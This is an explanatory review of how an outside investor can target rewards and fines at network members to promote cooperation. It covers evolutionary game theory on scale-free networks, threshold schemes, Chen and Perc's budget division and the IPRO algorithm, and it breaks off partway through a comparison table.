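# Targeting incentives at influential members of a network: what it costs to promote cooperation, fairness and AI safety

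## The problem: paying for cooperation from outside a network

Incentive targeting on networks is the problem of choosing which members of a connected population to pay or punish so that a desired behaviour spreads at a low cost. Researchers study it mostly with evolutionary game theory, in which simple agents play a game with their neighbours, collect payoffs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Most researchers in that field study how cooperation can arise among the agents unaided. Here, an outside investor pays for it. The investor is an institution that hands out rewards or penalties but does not play the game itself. *Cost Effective Interventions in Complex Networks Using Agent-Based Modelling and Simulations* (Cimpeanu, 2020) gives as examples drug prevention programmes, wildlife conservation, safety compliance in new technology, and bodies such as the UN or the EU that spend money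 to promote peace.

One plan is to pay the best-connected agents and let the rest copy them. Whether this saves money depends on the game, the copying rule and the shape of the network. Researchers worked out most of these factors for cooperation, and later applied the same approach to fair sharing and to safety among AI developers.

### Two goals

The investor wants a high level of the desired behaviour and a small bill. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, defines an incentive scheme (his word is "interference") as a sequence of decisions about which agents to invest in, aimed at the most cooperation for the least money. The individual reward, θ, is the amount the investor adds to one eligible agent's payoff in one round. If $n_t$ agents qualify in round $t$, the total cost is

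$$C = \theta \sum_t n_t .$$

The goals conflict because a reward for cooperators gets more expensive as it succeeds. In a population of 5,000 where half cooperate, paying every cooperator 1 costs 2,500 in the first round, and the cost rises towards 5,000 a round as the others start cooperating. The investor can save money by paying fewer agents or by paying each of them less, but either may leave enough defectors for defection to spread again. The payments then have to restart, and Cimpeanu's paper stresses that this can happen repeatedly. So the smallest θ need not give the lowest total cost. Paying 100 agents 20 each per round costs 4,000 over two rounds, while paying them 1 each per round costs 7,500 over 75 rounds.

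Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, simulate many combinations of scheme, eligibility threshold and θ. For each minimum level of cooperation, they look for the cheapest combination that reaches it, without setting an exchange rate between the two goals. The ranking of schemes therefore depends on the minimum, and the cheapest scheme for 75% cooperation may be a poor choice for 99%.

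### The game and the copying rules

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its standard form, which Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, set out for pairs of players, two cooperators each earn more than two defectors do, but a lone defector earns more than a cooperator in a cooperating pair, and a lone cooperator earns less than a defector in a defecting pair. Defection is then the better move whatever the partner does. The studies of rewards on scale-free networks use a weak version with a single parameter, the temptation $b$, where $1 < b \le 2$:

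| Payoff to the agent | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Agent defects | $b$ | 0 |

This Prisoner's Dilemma is weak because a player facing a defector earns nothing by either cooperating or defecting. Cimpeanu and his co-authors knew that cooperation already does fairly well in this version on networks with hubs (agents with very many connections), but they used it so they could compare their results directly with earlier work on square lattices, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their published results are for $b = 1.8$, so two cooperators earn 2 in total, a cooperator and a defector earn 1.8, and two defectors earn nothing.

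In every round, each agent plays all its neighbours, using the same move against each. The investor then adds θ once to each eligible agent's score, however many games the agent played, so an agent with a hundred neighbours gets the same supplement as an agent with two. That supplement can be very small relative to what a hub already earns.

After the payments, agents revise their behaviour. Under deterministic imitation an agent looks at all its neighbours and copies the one with the highest score, provided that score beats its own. Under stochastic imitation agent A picks one neighbour B at random and copies it with a probability that rises with B's advantage. The usual formula is the Fermi rule,

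$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(f_A - f_B)/K}},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two scores and $K$ sets the amount of noise. (Han writes the same rule with an intensity of selection β, which is $1/K$.) Cimpeanu and colleagues use $K = 0.1$. At that setting A copies an equally successful neighbour half the time, a neighbour ahead by 0.1 about 73% of the time, and a neighbour ahead by 0.5 more than 99% of the time. When scores differ by whole units, as they routinely do around hubs, very little randomness remains in the comparison. What remains is the draw of the neighbour. A hub with a hundred neighbours, only one of whom earns more than it does, will notice that neighbour in about one round in a hundred, whereas under deterministic imitation it would switch at once.

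The copying rule also affects the total cost. Agents in the deterministic model never change behaviour spontaneously, so once everyone cooperates, they keep cooperating and the investor stops paying. Those simulations cover 5,000 agents for at most 75 rounds. The stochastic simulations cover 2,000 agents and always run for the full 500 rounds, so a scheme that pays every cooperator keeps paying even after cooperation has taken over. For these reasons, the paper does not compare total costs across the two rules.

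### Summed or averaged payoffs

An agent's score can be the sum of its payoffs over all its connections (accumulated payoffs) or that sum divided by its number of connections, called its degree (degree-normalised payoffs). The choice hardly matters on a lattice because everyone has the same number of neighbours, so dividing by that number only changes how strongly payoff differences count (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*). In networks where degrees differ, dividing removes the advantage of having many partners and can eliminate the networks' entire benefit to cooperation.

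Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, traced the transition with a weight α between the two:

$$\bar{P}_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\frac{P_i}{k_i},$$

where $P_i$ is agent $i$'s summed payoff and $k_i$ its degree. With summed payoffs (α = 1) cooperators dominated for every $b$ between 1 and 2. With fully normalised payoffs (α = 0) they practically died out once $b$ passed 1.2, much as on a regular network. The authors also recorded who copied whom. Behaviour spread from agents with more connections to agents with fewer for every α above zero, and only at α = 0 did the flow reverse. Cooperators even held the hubs most of the time when α was close to zero, but hubs then changed sides so often that they could not pass cooperation on. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) likewise finds that poorly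 connected agents matter much more for the spread of cooperation when payoffs are averages.

The case for targeting hubs therefore depends on summing payoffs, which is disputed. There is a sensible reason to average them instead, as *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation* explains. People have limited time and energy, and somebody with very many contacts is unlikely to deal with all of them in every round. The same paper still favours summing, arguing that well-known people and leaders generally earn more than ordinary people, and that averaging can leave them with less. That is plausible for celebrities and large firms, but less so where each extra relationship takes effort away from the others. Han's survey describes an agent's score as an average over its interactions, but the two cooperation studies on scale-free networks that he co-wrote, in 2019 and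 2023, both sum payoffs.

### How the networks grow

In a scale-free network, most agents have few connections and a few have very many, and the share of agents with $k$ connections falls roughly as a power of $k$. Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* reports this pattern in film actors' shared credits, links between web pages and scientific citations, and proposes how it could arise. Their model network starts with a few nodes. At each step a new node joins and forms $m$ links to existing nodes, choosing each with a probability proportional to the number of links it already has. Earlier nodes have more time to collect links, and the more they have, the more likely they are to gain others. A node that joined at step $t_i$ has on average about $m\sqrt{t/t_i}$ links by step $t$. When the network grew in the same way but new nodes chose among existing nodes with equal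 probability, the very large hubs disappeared.

This is the BA network. The incentive studies build it with two links per new agent, which makes the average degree four. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin, in *Structure of Growing Networks*, derived the exact distribution of degrees for a large network, and *Asymptotic behavior and distributional limits of preferential attachment graphs* (2014) later obtained the same formula as a rigorous limit. For two links per newcomer the share of agents with exactly $k$ connections is

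$$P(k) = \frac{12}{k(k+1)(k+2)} = 6\left[\frac{1}{k(k+1)} - \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}\right].$$

Written as a difference, the terms cancel in a sum, and the share of agents with at least $K$ connections comes out as

$$\frac{6}{K(K+1)}.$$

At $K = 3$ this is one half, so half of all agents have only the two links they arrived with. About 5.5% have ten or more links, and in a population of 5,000 about a dozen have fifty or more. By the same formula, the 5.5% with at least ten links hold about 27% of all link ends. An investor who pays only those agents has few recipients, but they are linked to a large part of the network.

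Clustering measures how often two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. In BA networks it tends to zero as the network grows, as *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (2008) notes, which is not true of most real social networks. The incentive studies therefore add a second model, the DMS network, named after Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin, who introduced it in *Generic scale of the "scale-free" growing networks*. It starts from a triangle, and each new node connects to both ends of a randomly chosen existing link, which forms another triangle. A node with ten links is five times as likely as a node with two to be at an end of the chosen link, so hubs form even though the rule doesn't explicitly favour well-connected nodes. In a large network the degree distribution is $12/(k(k+1)(k+2))$, the same as in BA networks. Since the two models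 have equally many hubs, a difference in outcome between them suggests an effect of how the agents around the hubs connect to one another, of which clustering is the most visible part.

### Three rules for choosing whom to pay

Cimpeanu, Santos and Han compare three families of scheme. All of them reward cooperators only, and each has a threshold between 0 and 1.

The population-based scheme (POP) bases payments on $x_c$, the fraction of all agents who cooperate. The investor pays every cooperator when $x_c \le p_c$ and nobody when $x_c > p_c$. With a low threshold $p_c$, the investor pays only when cooperation is rare.

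The neighbourhood-based scheme (NEB) applies the same comparison to each cooperator's neighbourhood. The investor pays a cooperator if the fraction of its neighbours who cooperate is at most $n_c$. If the threshold is low, the investor pays only cooperators whose neighbours nearly all defect. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) had called this scheme LC and used the number of cooperating neighbours instead of the fraction. The change matters for hubs, because three cooperating neighbours may be all the neighbours that a poorly connected agent has, but they are under 4% of the neighbours of a hub with eighty.

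In the influence-based scheme (NI), the investor pays a cooperator if its influence is at least $c_I$. The 2019 paper defines influence as the agent's degree divided by the largest degree in the network. Raising $c_I$ narrows the scheme, until at 1 only the best-connected agent or agents can qualify, whereas raising $p_c$ or $n_c$ widens POP or NEB. With a threshold of 1 in POP or NEB, or 0 in NI, the investor pays every cooperator in every round.

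Influence is measured relative to the most connected agent, so even a low threshold can exclude most of the population. In a BA network of 5,000 agents, the growth formula gives the oldest agents around 140 links. If 140 is the maximum, $c_I = 0.05$ requires at least seven links, which only about 11% of agents have. The 2023 paper describes this value as excluding the bottom 5% of agents by degree, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 definition. No degree cut-off could exclude only the bottom 5% anyway, because half the agents are tied at two links.

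The schemes also differ in what the investor has to know. For POP, the investor needs one overall figure and must be able to identify the cooperators to pay them. NI also requires each agent's number of connections, which takes almost no effort to find on a social media site. For NEB, the investor needs to know how every cooperator's neighbours behave. An investor who knows this already knows how many connections each cooperator has, so combining NEB with NI requires no further observation. The total cost does not include the cost of gathering any of this information.

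### A hub and its leaves

A small star network shows how much a hub is worth to the investor and how much it costs to win one over. The hub has five leaves (agents with very few connections, here only one, to the hub). Four of the leaves cooperate and the fifth defects. The example uses $b = 1.8$, summed payoffs and deterministic imitation.

Suppose the hub cooperates. It earns 1 from each of its four cooperating leaves and nothing from the fifth, which defects, for a total of 4. The defecting leaf earns 1.8 from the hub. Because the hub earned more, the leaf copies it, and the whole star cooperates in the next round with no payment from anyone.

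Now suppose the hub defects. It earns 1.8 from each of its four cooperating leaves, 7.2 in total, and the leaves earn nothing. If nobody intervenes, all four copy the hub. To get the hub to cooperate, the investor has to raise one leaf's payoff above the hub's, which takes a reward of more than 7.2. A leaf with a second link to a cooperator elsewhere would already earn 1, so it would need a little over 6.2.

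Even that payment is not enough on its own, because while the hub copies the one paid leaf, the three unpaid cooperators copy the hub and defect. In the next round the hub cooperates, but four of its leaves defect. It earns 1 from the one leaf that still cooperates, while each defector earns 1.8, so it will switch back unless the investor now pays it more than 0.8. With that payment, the hub has the highest score in the star and all the leaves copy it. The two payments total just over 8. Rewarding all four cooperating leaves in the first round would also work and needs no follow-up, but it costs more than 28.8.

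The three schemes cannot improvise like this, because they apply one fixed θ by rule. With θ = 7.3 and middling thresholds, they would spend the following in the first round:

| Scheme | Hub defects | Hub cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| POP, $p_c = 0.7$ | four leaves, 29.2 | nobody |
| NEB, $n_c = 0.5$ | four leaves, 29.2 | nobody |
| NI, $c_I = 0.5$ | nobody | the hub, 7.3 |

POP and NEB pay where the money is needed, and the whole star switches to cooperation. If θ were 5, they would spend 20, but the hub would still be ahead at 7.2 and the star would end up defecting. NI pays a cooperating hub, which needed no help, and does nothing about a defecting hub, because only cooperators qualify. This last result is partly an artefact of the star having a single hub, but any scheme that rewards only cooperating hubs can protect and strengthen them, while reaching a defecting hub only through a neighbour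 who out-earns it.

Defecting hubs also weaken themselves. After the four leaves have copied the hub, it has nobody left to exploit and earns nothing. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe this as negative feedback. Successful defectors turn their neighbours into defectors, so their own scores fall, while successful cooperators gain from every neighbour they convert. In one run by Szolnoki and his co-authors at $b = 1.5$, the last defecting hub held out for about 16,000 simulation steps before a cooperating hub overtook it, and the defectors around it switched soon afterwards. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) reports the same sequence in BA networks with a small charge for each link. Cooperation dips when a hub defects, then recovers as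 the hub's advantage fades.

The price of converting a hub therefore changes over time. If a single cooperating leaf survived beside the defecting hub, the hub would earn 1.8, and a reward just above 1.8 would be enough to convert it. A few rounds earlier, the price was 7.2. Waiting can save the investor money as long as some cooperator is left to pay, but cooperating hubs may start defecting in the meantime. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that in a pair of linked stars, cooperation usually spreads to one hub, then to a cluster around it, then to the other hub, and only then to the rest. A hub that copies even one defecting neighbour before its cluster is complete can undo the whole process.

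Much of this changes if payoffs are averaged over connections. The cooperating hub's 4 becomes 0.8, below the defecting leaf's 1.8, so the hub copies the leaf. In Szolnoki's formula, the cooperating hub stays ahead of that leaf only while α is above roughly 0.31. Getting the defecting hub to cooperate costs 1.44 instead of 7.2 if the investor adds the reward after the averaging, but the investor has less reason to do it.

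When payoffs are summed, the investor has to pay more to convert a larger hub. In a BA network of 5,000 agents, one of the oldest might have 140 links. If half its neighbours cooperate at the start, it earns 126 by defecting. A neighbouring cooperator with two links earns at most 1 from its other neighbour, so the investor would have to add more than 125 in a single round to lift that agent's score above the hub's. Offering the same sum to all 2,500 initial cooperators would cost over 300,000. A cooperating hub of the same size, also with half its neighbours cooperating, already earns 70. If the two hubs are neighbours, a reward of a little over 56 to the cooperating one is enough to make the other cooperate.

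## 2014: dividing a fixed budget by number of connections

An investor with a fixed sum to spend in each round has to find the best way to divide it, rather than the smallest reward that works. Chen and Perc (2014), in *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, asked whether well-connected agents should get a larger share than others, a smaller one or the same. The answer for rewards differs from the answer for fines.

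### The game and the sharing rule

Their agents play a public goods game, in which each member of a group either cooperates by contributing 1 to a common pool or defects by contributing nothing. The pool is multiplied by an enhancement factor $r$, and all members, including defectors, split it equally. In a group of $G$ members with $n_c$ cooperators, a defector earns $rn_c/G$ and a cooperator earns $rn_c/G - 1$. A cooperator gets back only $r/G$ from its own contribution of 1, so defecting earns more whenever $r < G$.

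Every agent on the network is the centre of one group, made up of itself and its neighbours. An agent with $k$ connections therefore belongs to $k+1$ groups and plays one game in each per round, making the same move in all of them. In Chen and Perc's model, cooperators contribute 1 to each game, so a cooperating hub with 49 neighbours contributes 50 per round, while a cooperator with two neighbours contributes 3. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) report in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* that unequal numbers of connections strongly promote cooperation in this game only if each cooperator instead divides one fixed contribution among all its games.

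The investor gives each group a budget in proportion to its size. A group centred on an agent with $k_x$ connections gets $(k_x+1)\delta$, where δ is the average incentive per member. If the money is for rewards, a cooperator with $k_y$ connections receives

$$\frac{k_y^{\alpha}}{\sum_{z} k_z^{\alpha}}\,(k_x+1)\,\delta ,$$

where the sum runs over the cooperators in the group. If the money is for punishment, the same expression gives the fine on a defector, and the sum runs over the defectors. The exponent α (unrelated to the α in Szolnoki's formula) tilts the shares. They are equal at α = 0, they favour high-degree agents when α is positive, and they favour low-degree agents when α is negative.

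For example, a group of five with δ = 0.3 has a budget of 1.5. The central agent, which has four links, cooperates, and so do a hub with 16 links and a leaf with two. Another leaf and an agent with eight links defect.

| Member (links) | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: cooperating leaf (2) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Reward: cooperating centre (4) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Reward: cooperating hub (16) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
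| Fine: defecting leaf (2) | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Fine: defecting agent (8) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

At $r = 2$, each cooperator earns 0.2 from the game and each defector earns 1.2. Equal rewards raise all three cooperators to 0.7, which is still less than the defectors earn. With α = 1, the hub gets 1.29, more than either defector, while the cooperating leaf gets only 0.34. If others copy the hub, one hub that earns more than the defectors can be worth more to the investor than three cooperators who all earn less.

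Chen and Perc's "equal" scheme makes rewards equal only within a group. A hub with 16 links collects from 17 groups and a leaf with two links from only three, so if everyone cooperates at δ = 0.3, the hub receives 5.1 in total and the leaf 0.9. A positive α widens this gap. The flat reward θ of the Prisoner's Dilemma studies would give both the same amount. To come close to that in this model, the investor would need an α of about −1, which Chen and Perc class as favouring low-degree agents.

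With equal shares, individual rewards also shrink and individual fines grow as cooperation spreads. A cooperator's reward in a group is δ divided by the fraction of members who cooperate, and a defector's fine is δ divided by the fraction who defect. In a group of five at $r = 2$, an agent saves 0.6 by defecting. If the other four cooperate and δ is 0.3, defecting forfeits a reward of 0.3 under the reward scheme but brings a fine of 1.5 under the punishment scheme. When nearly everyone cooperates, the same budget therefore deters defection much more strongly as fines than as rewards, although agents in the model copy their neighbours and do not make this calculation.

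Chen and Perc ran the game on BA networks of 1,000 to 10,000 agents and averaged the results over 100 independent starting conditions. Agents compared their accumulated or degree-normalised payoffs with those of a random neighbour, then copied that neighbour with a probability given by the Fermi rule with $K = 0.1$.

### Rewards when payoffs accumulate

At $r = 1$ the pool pays back exactly what the cooperators put in, so the group as a whole gains nothing from cooperation. If δ is below 0.2, defectors take over at every value of α. With an intermediate budget, cooperation peaks when α is close to zero.

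Chen and Perc explain the peak by comparing cooperators and defectors of the same degree, at δ = 0.5. With equal shares, cooperators earn more than defectors at every degree and take over the whole network. When α is negative, the rewards go mainly to cooperating leaves. These earn more than defecting leaves, but not enough to spread cooperation to better-connected nodes, where cooperators earn less than defectors, so defectors keep most of the network. When α is positive, the rewards favour hubs. Cooperating hubs do well and convert some of the leaves around them, but cooperating leaves earn less than defecting ones, so cooperators become the majority but some defectors survive.

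At $r = 2$, cooperation is highest when α is large. With δ = 0.3, cooperating leaves again earn less than defecting leaves at first. But this time, once cooperators have taken all the hubs, the two earn about the same, and cooperation can spread through the rest of the network. A likely reason is that each contribution is now worth twice as much to the group, so when the investor pays hubs to cooperate, neighbouring leaves gain more and need less payment to keep cooperating.

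So hub-weighted rewards work best where cooperation is already productive. With a large budget, however, cooperation rises with α even at $r = 1$, because rewards alone can make cooperating hubs rich enough to lead others to cooperate. The paper's abstract omits this exception. The 2017 review by Perc and colleagues also recommends equal rewards whenever $r$ is low, but that advice holds only for intermediate budgets and would be wrong for an investor with a large one.

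### Fines when payoffs accumulate

The pattern looks similar for fines. At $r = 1$, a small budget fails under every division, an intermediate budget works best with roughly equal fines, and a large budget brings full cooperation whatever α is. At $r = 2$ with an intermediate budget, cooperation rises as the investor fines defecting hubs more heavily.

But a wrong division does more damage here. At $r = 1$ and δ = 0.5, equal fines give cooperators the advantage at every degree, and they take over. If α is negative, defecting hubs pay small fines, keep their high scores and spread defection to the leaves until no cooperators remain. Cooperators also die out if α is positive, though the reason is less obvious.

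This happens because accumulating payoffs multiplies losses as well as gains. At $r = 1$, an agent that cooperates in a group of five where two of the other four members also cooperate loses 0.4 per game. A leaf that plays three such games ends the round at −1.2, and a hub that plays fifty ends it at about −20. Defecting hubs would normally be far ahead, but the heavy fines push them below zero too. Defecting leaves, which the investor barely fines, then have the highest scores. Cooperating leaves copy them, and defection spreads through the middle-degree agents to the hubs. Fining defecting hubs therefore doesn't spread cooperation, because no agents copy the cooperators that replace them.

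With $r = 2$, the same cooperator gains 0.2 per game, or 0.6 in total for the leaf and about 10 for the hub. Cooperating hubs now have positive scores and earn more than the defecting hubs that the investor fines, so they keep cooperating and their neighbours copy them. Punishing hubs more heavily is good policy under these conditions because it helps cooperators replace defectors at the hubs, where others will copy them.

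### When agents compare averages

Normalising payoffs by degree removes most of the hubs' advantage, but Chen and Perc conclude that the best way to divide rewards stays the same. This is broadly true, since equal shares are sometimes best at low $r$ and hub-weighted rewards do better as $r$ rises. But at $r = 1$ with normalised payoffs, cooperation increases with α at intermediate budgets and peaks near equal shares at high budgets. With accumulated payoffs, these two patterns are swapped. Chen and Perc nevertheless write in their discussion that equal sharing is best at intermediate budgets under both kinds of payoff. Perhaps "intermediate" covers different values of δ in the two cases, but an investor would need to know those values to apply the rule.

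Normalisation changes the recommendation for fines. At $r = 1$ and $r = 2$, roughly equal fines still work best over some range of intermediate budgets, though the range is narrower at $r = 2$. At $r = 3$, cooperation no longer peaks at roughly equal fines, and in a narrow band of intermediate budgets it falls as α rises. In that band, the investor should fine defecting leaves more heavily than defecting hubs.

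Chen and Perc attribute this to cooperating leaves, whose payoffs are positive at $r = 3$ and can be the highest in the network after normalisation. Part of the leaves' lead comes from the formula, which divides an agent's total by its $k$ connections although it played $k+1$ games. A gain of 0.2 per game becomes 0.3 for a leaf with two links and 0.204 for a hub with fifty. A leaf-centred group with three members also poses no dilemma at $r = 3$, because a contribution returns in full to the agent who made it. If each new agent joins the network with two links, about half of all groups have three members.

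Cooperation can therefore start among the leaves and spread inwards, as long as fines keep defecting leaves from doing equally well. When α is positive, most of the punishment falls on a few defecting hubs, while the many defecting leaves escape almost entirely and pass defection on to everyone else. This fits the Prisoner's Dilemma results of Szolnoki and colleagues and *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, in which poorly connected agents did much more of the spreading once payoffs were averaged.

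The principle of fining defectors whom others would otherwise copy seems sound, but the evidence for the reversal is thinner than the abstract suggests. Chen and Perc show accumulated payoffs at $r = 1$ and $r = 2$, and find a case for treating hubs leniently only at $r = 3$ with normalised payoffs. At $r = 2$, where the two kinds of payoff can be compared directly, the contrast is between fining hubs more and fining everyone about equally.

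*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that hubs are secure. Its model also charges cooperators a fixed cost per game, but agents weigh a neighbour's payoff against how common its behaviour is nearby. On scale-free networks this conformity reduced cooperation, because hubs became open to influence from their many poorly connected neighbours. If real agents conform in this way, a rich cooperating hub may not stay cooperative for long, and an investor who relies on it would have to support cooperation among its neighbours too.

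In *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025) studied a related allocation problem with no outside investor, in which cooperators choose which neighbour receives the benefit they produce. If cooperators give everything to their best-connected neighbour, cooperating hubs become influential but also enrich neighbouring hubs that defect. In the best arrangement, low-degree agents gave to hubs and hubs gave to low-degree agents. Chen and Perc's investor avoids part of this problem by rewarding only cooperators, although defecting hubs still collect their share of every common pool.

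### A fixed budget is not a minimum bill

Chen and Perc maximise cooperation for a given δ. Each round, the investor spends δ times the number of agents times the average group size, whatever the value of α. With 5,000 agents and an average of four links, the average group has five members, so the investor spends 25,000δ a round, or 7,500 at δ = 0.3. Rewards keep costing this much as long as every group contains a cooperator, even once everyone cooperates. Fines cost nothing once no defectors are left.

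An investor who wants to save money could still use their results to find the smallest δ that achieves the required level of cooperation for each α, then choose the α for which that δ is lowest. This would give the lowest budget per round, but not necessarily the lowest total cost. The total also depends on how many rounds the change takes and whether the investor can stop paying afterwards, as the threshold schemes POP and NEB allow. *First carrot, then stick*, which Chen wrote with Sasaki, Brännström and Dieckmann, measures cumulative cost and time to full cooperation, but in a population without a network.

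Chen returned to the cost problem on networks in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*. They set a target level of cooperation and derive the cheapest incentive that reaches it on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The best incentive stays constant over time and is the same size whether it is a reward or a fine. The total cost differs, because the investor pays rewards to a growing group and imposes fines on a shrinking one. For a rise from 50% to 99% cooperation, their formulas make rewards about 18 times as expensive as fines. The formulas exaggerate the gap by squaring the spending at each moment before adding it up, but without squaring, rewards still cost almost six times as much. In simulations on scale-free networks, the derived incentive also had the lowest cost, though it was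 the same for hubs and leaves.

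## 2017 to 2022: algorithms that choose whom to pay

Chen and Perc's investor follows a formula based only on how many connections each agent has. An investor who also knows everyone's payoffs can simulate the effect of each possible reward and choose the one with the best value. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, developed this approach from control theory, the study of how to steer a system into a chosen state. They proved that rewards can never backfire in coordination games, where agents do better when their neighbours match them, but the proof does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma.

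### Paying agents so that others copy them

In their model, every agent plays strategy A or strategy B against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs, which can differ from agent to agent. Agents revise their strategies one at a time by deterministic imitation, and keep their current strategy if A-players and B-players tie for the highest payoff. They can take turns in any order, as long as every agent keeps getting turns.

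The network starts at an equilibrium, a state in which no agent would switch if its turn came. The investor wants everyone to play A and offers rewards for doing so. It either looks for the smallest uniform reward that converts the whole network, or sets a separate reward for each agent and tries to minimize the sum, which is a rate of spending rather than the total cost.

Because imitators respond only to what their neighbours earn, the investor has to pay agents who already play A and have at least one B-playing neighbour. Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022) point out in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* that if every agent in a network of imitators plays B, no reward can make any of them switch to A.

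### Why rewards do no harm in coordination games

Write $\pi_{AB}$ for what an agent earns by playing A against a neighbour who plays B, and so on. The theorem requires that for every agent

$$\pi_{AA} > \pi_{AB} \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_{BB} > \pi_{BA}.$$

Each agent must earn more from a neighbour who plays the same strategy, whether A or B, than from one who plays the other. If this holds and the network starts at an equilibrium, no agent ever switches from A to B after the investor offers rewards for A, and the network settles at a new equilibrium that does not depend on the order in which agents take turns.

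In the first step of the proof, some B-players switch to A. The existing A-players earn at least as much as before, because they can only gain matching neighbours. The remaining B-players can only lose matching neighbours, so none of them earns more. An agent whose highest-earning neighbour was an A-player therefore still has an A-player as its highest-earning neighbour. Riehl and colleagues call a network with this property A-coordinating.

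Suppose some agent leaves A, and consider the first to do so. Either at the starting equilibrium or when it switched to A, this agent had no reason to prefer B. Since then, agents have only moved from B to A, and the rewards have only raised the payoffs of A-players. By the previous step, the agent still has no reason to prefer B, which contradicts its leaving A.

The outcome is unique because any two orders of turns convert the same agents. The first agent to switch under one order also switches under the other, since by its turn there are at least as many A-players as when it switched under the first order. The same argument applies to the second agent to switch, then the third, and so on. With $n$ agents, at most $n$ switches can occur.

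This means that the investor can find out exactly what a reward will achieve by running a single simulation, in any order, and that a later reward can't undo an earlier one.

### One reward for everyone

The following network of six agents satisfies the condition. An A-player earns 3 from each neighbour who plays A and loses 1 for each who plays B. A B-player earns 1 from each neighbour who plays B and nothing from the others.

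| Agent | Neighbours | Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | A | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 6 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 6 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 6 | B | 1 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5 | B | 3 |

No agent would switch. Agent 1 earns nothing, but its neighbour agent 2 earns 2, more than any of agent 1's B-playing neighbours. Agents 3, 4 and 5 are all neighbours of agent 6, which earns 3.

Riehl and colleagues add the uniform reward to every game an agent plays, so agent 1 would receive it four times a round and agent 2 twice. Increasing the reward can make a difference only at values where some A-player's payoff becomes equal to some B-player's. Each such value is the gap between the two payoffs divided by the A-player's degree, so there are finitely many candidates. For this network they are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2.

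Since a higher reward never converts fewer agents, the investor doesn't need to test every candidate. It simulates a reward just above the middle candidate, then discards the upper or lower half of the list depending on the result. Here it would try just above 3/4 and then just above 1/2, which both convert everyone, and then just above 1/3, which converts nobody. After these three simulations, the investor knows that the reward only needs to exceed 1/2. A list of a thousand candidates would take about ten simulations. However, once all six agents play A, they together collect this reward in 16 games a round, so the investor pays a little over 8 per round.

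### IPRO: the most conversions for the money

With individual rewards, the investor first needs a price for each eligible agent. To convert a B-playing neighbour $j$, agent $i$ has to earn more than every B-player among $j$ and $j$'s neighbours. The cheapest conversion available through agent $i$ therefore costs just over

$$\check r_i = \min_j \max_k u_k - u_i ,$$

where $u$ is an agent's payoff, $j$ runs over $i$'s B-playing neighbours and $k$ over the B-players that $j$ compares itself with. (The 2017 paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, although its text describes the cheapest conversion. Sakhaei and colleagues print the minimum.) The price here is an addition to the agent's whole payoff for the round.

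The algorithm, called iterative potential-to-reward optimization (IPRO), simulates each of these purchases until the network settles. It then pays the agent with the highest value of

$$\frac{(\Delta\Phi)^{\alpha}}{\check r_i^{\,\beta}},$$

and starts again from the new equilibrium until everyone plays A. Φ counts each agent's A-playing neighbours and adds up the counts, which is the same as adding up the degrees of all A-players. Converting an agent with ten links thus counts for five times as much as converting one with two. The exponents α and β set how much reach and price matter, and both are 1 in the standard version.

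In the six-agent network, only agents 1 and 2 are eligible.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 | 2 |
| Reward needed, just over | 3 | 1 |
| Agents converted | 4 | 4 |
| Increase in Φ | 10 | 10 |
| Increase per unit of reward | 3.3 | 10 |

IPRO pays agent 2, whose payoff rises just above 3, so agent 3 copies it. Agent 3 then earns 5 and agent 1 earns 4, while agent 6 drops to 2 because it has lost a matching neighbour. Agents 4 and 5 copy agent 1, agent 6 copies agent 3, and the whole network plays A, with only agent 2 paid. Targeting agent 1, which has the most links, would get the same result but cost three times as much, because three of those links lead to B-players and lower its payoff. The investor could withdraw agent 2's reward once agent 3 has switched, since agent 2 then earns 6 without it, but IPRO does not check for this saving.

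### Degree targeting comes close

Riehl and colleagues tested IPRO on random networks made by scattering agents over a square and linking those within a certain distance of each other. They compared it with simpler rules that pay a random eligible agent, the one with the most links, the one with the highest payoff, the cheapest one, or the one that raises Φ most regardless of price. For networks of 20 agents, they also found the optimum by trying every sequence of payments. The table gives the mean incentive under each rule in three sets of simulations, which varied the size of the network, how densely it was connected, and how much payoffs differed between agents.

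| Rule | Size | Density | Payoff differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Largest rise in Φ | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.131 |
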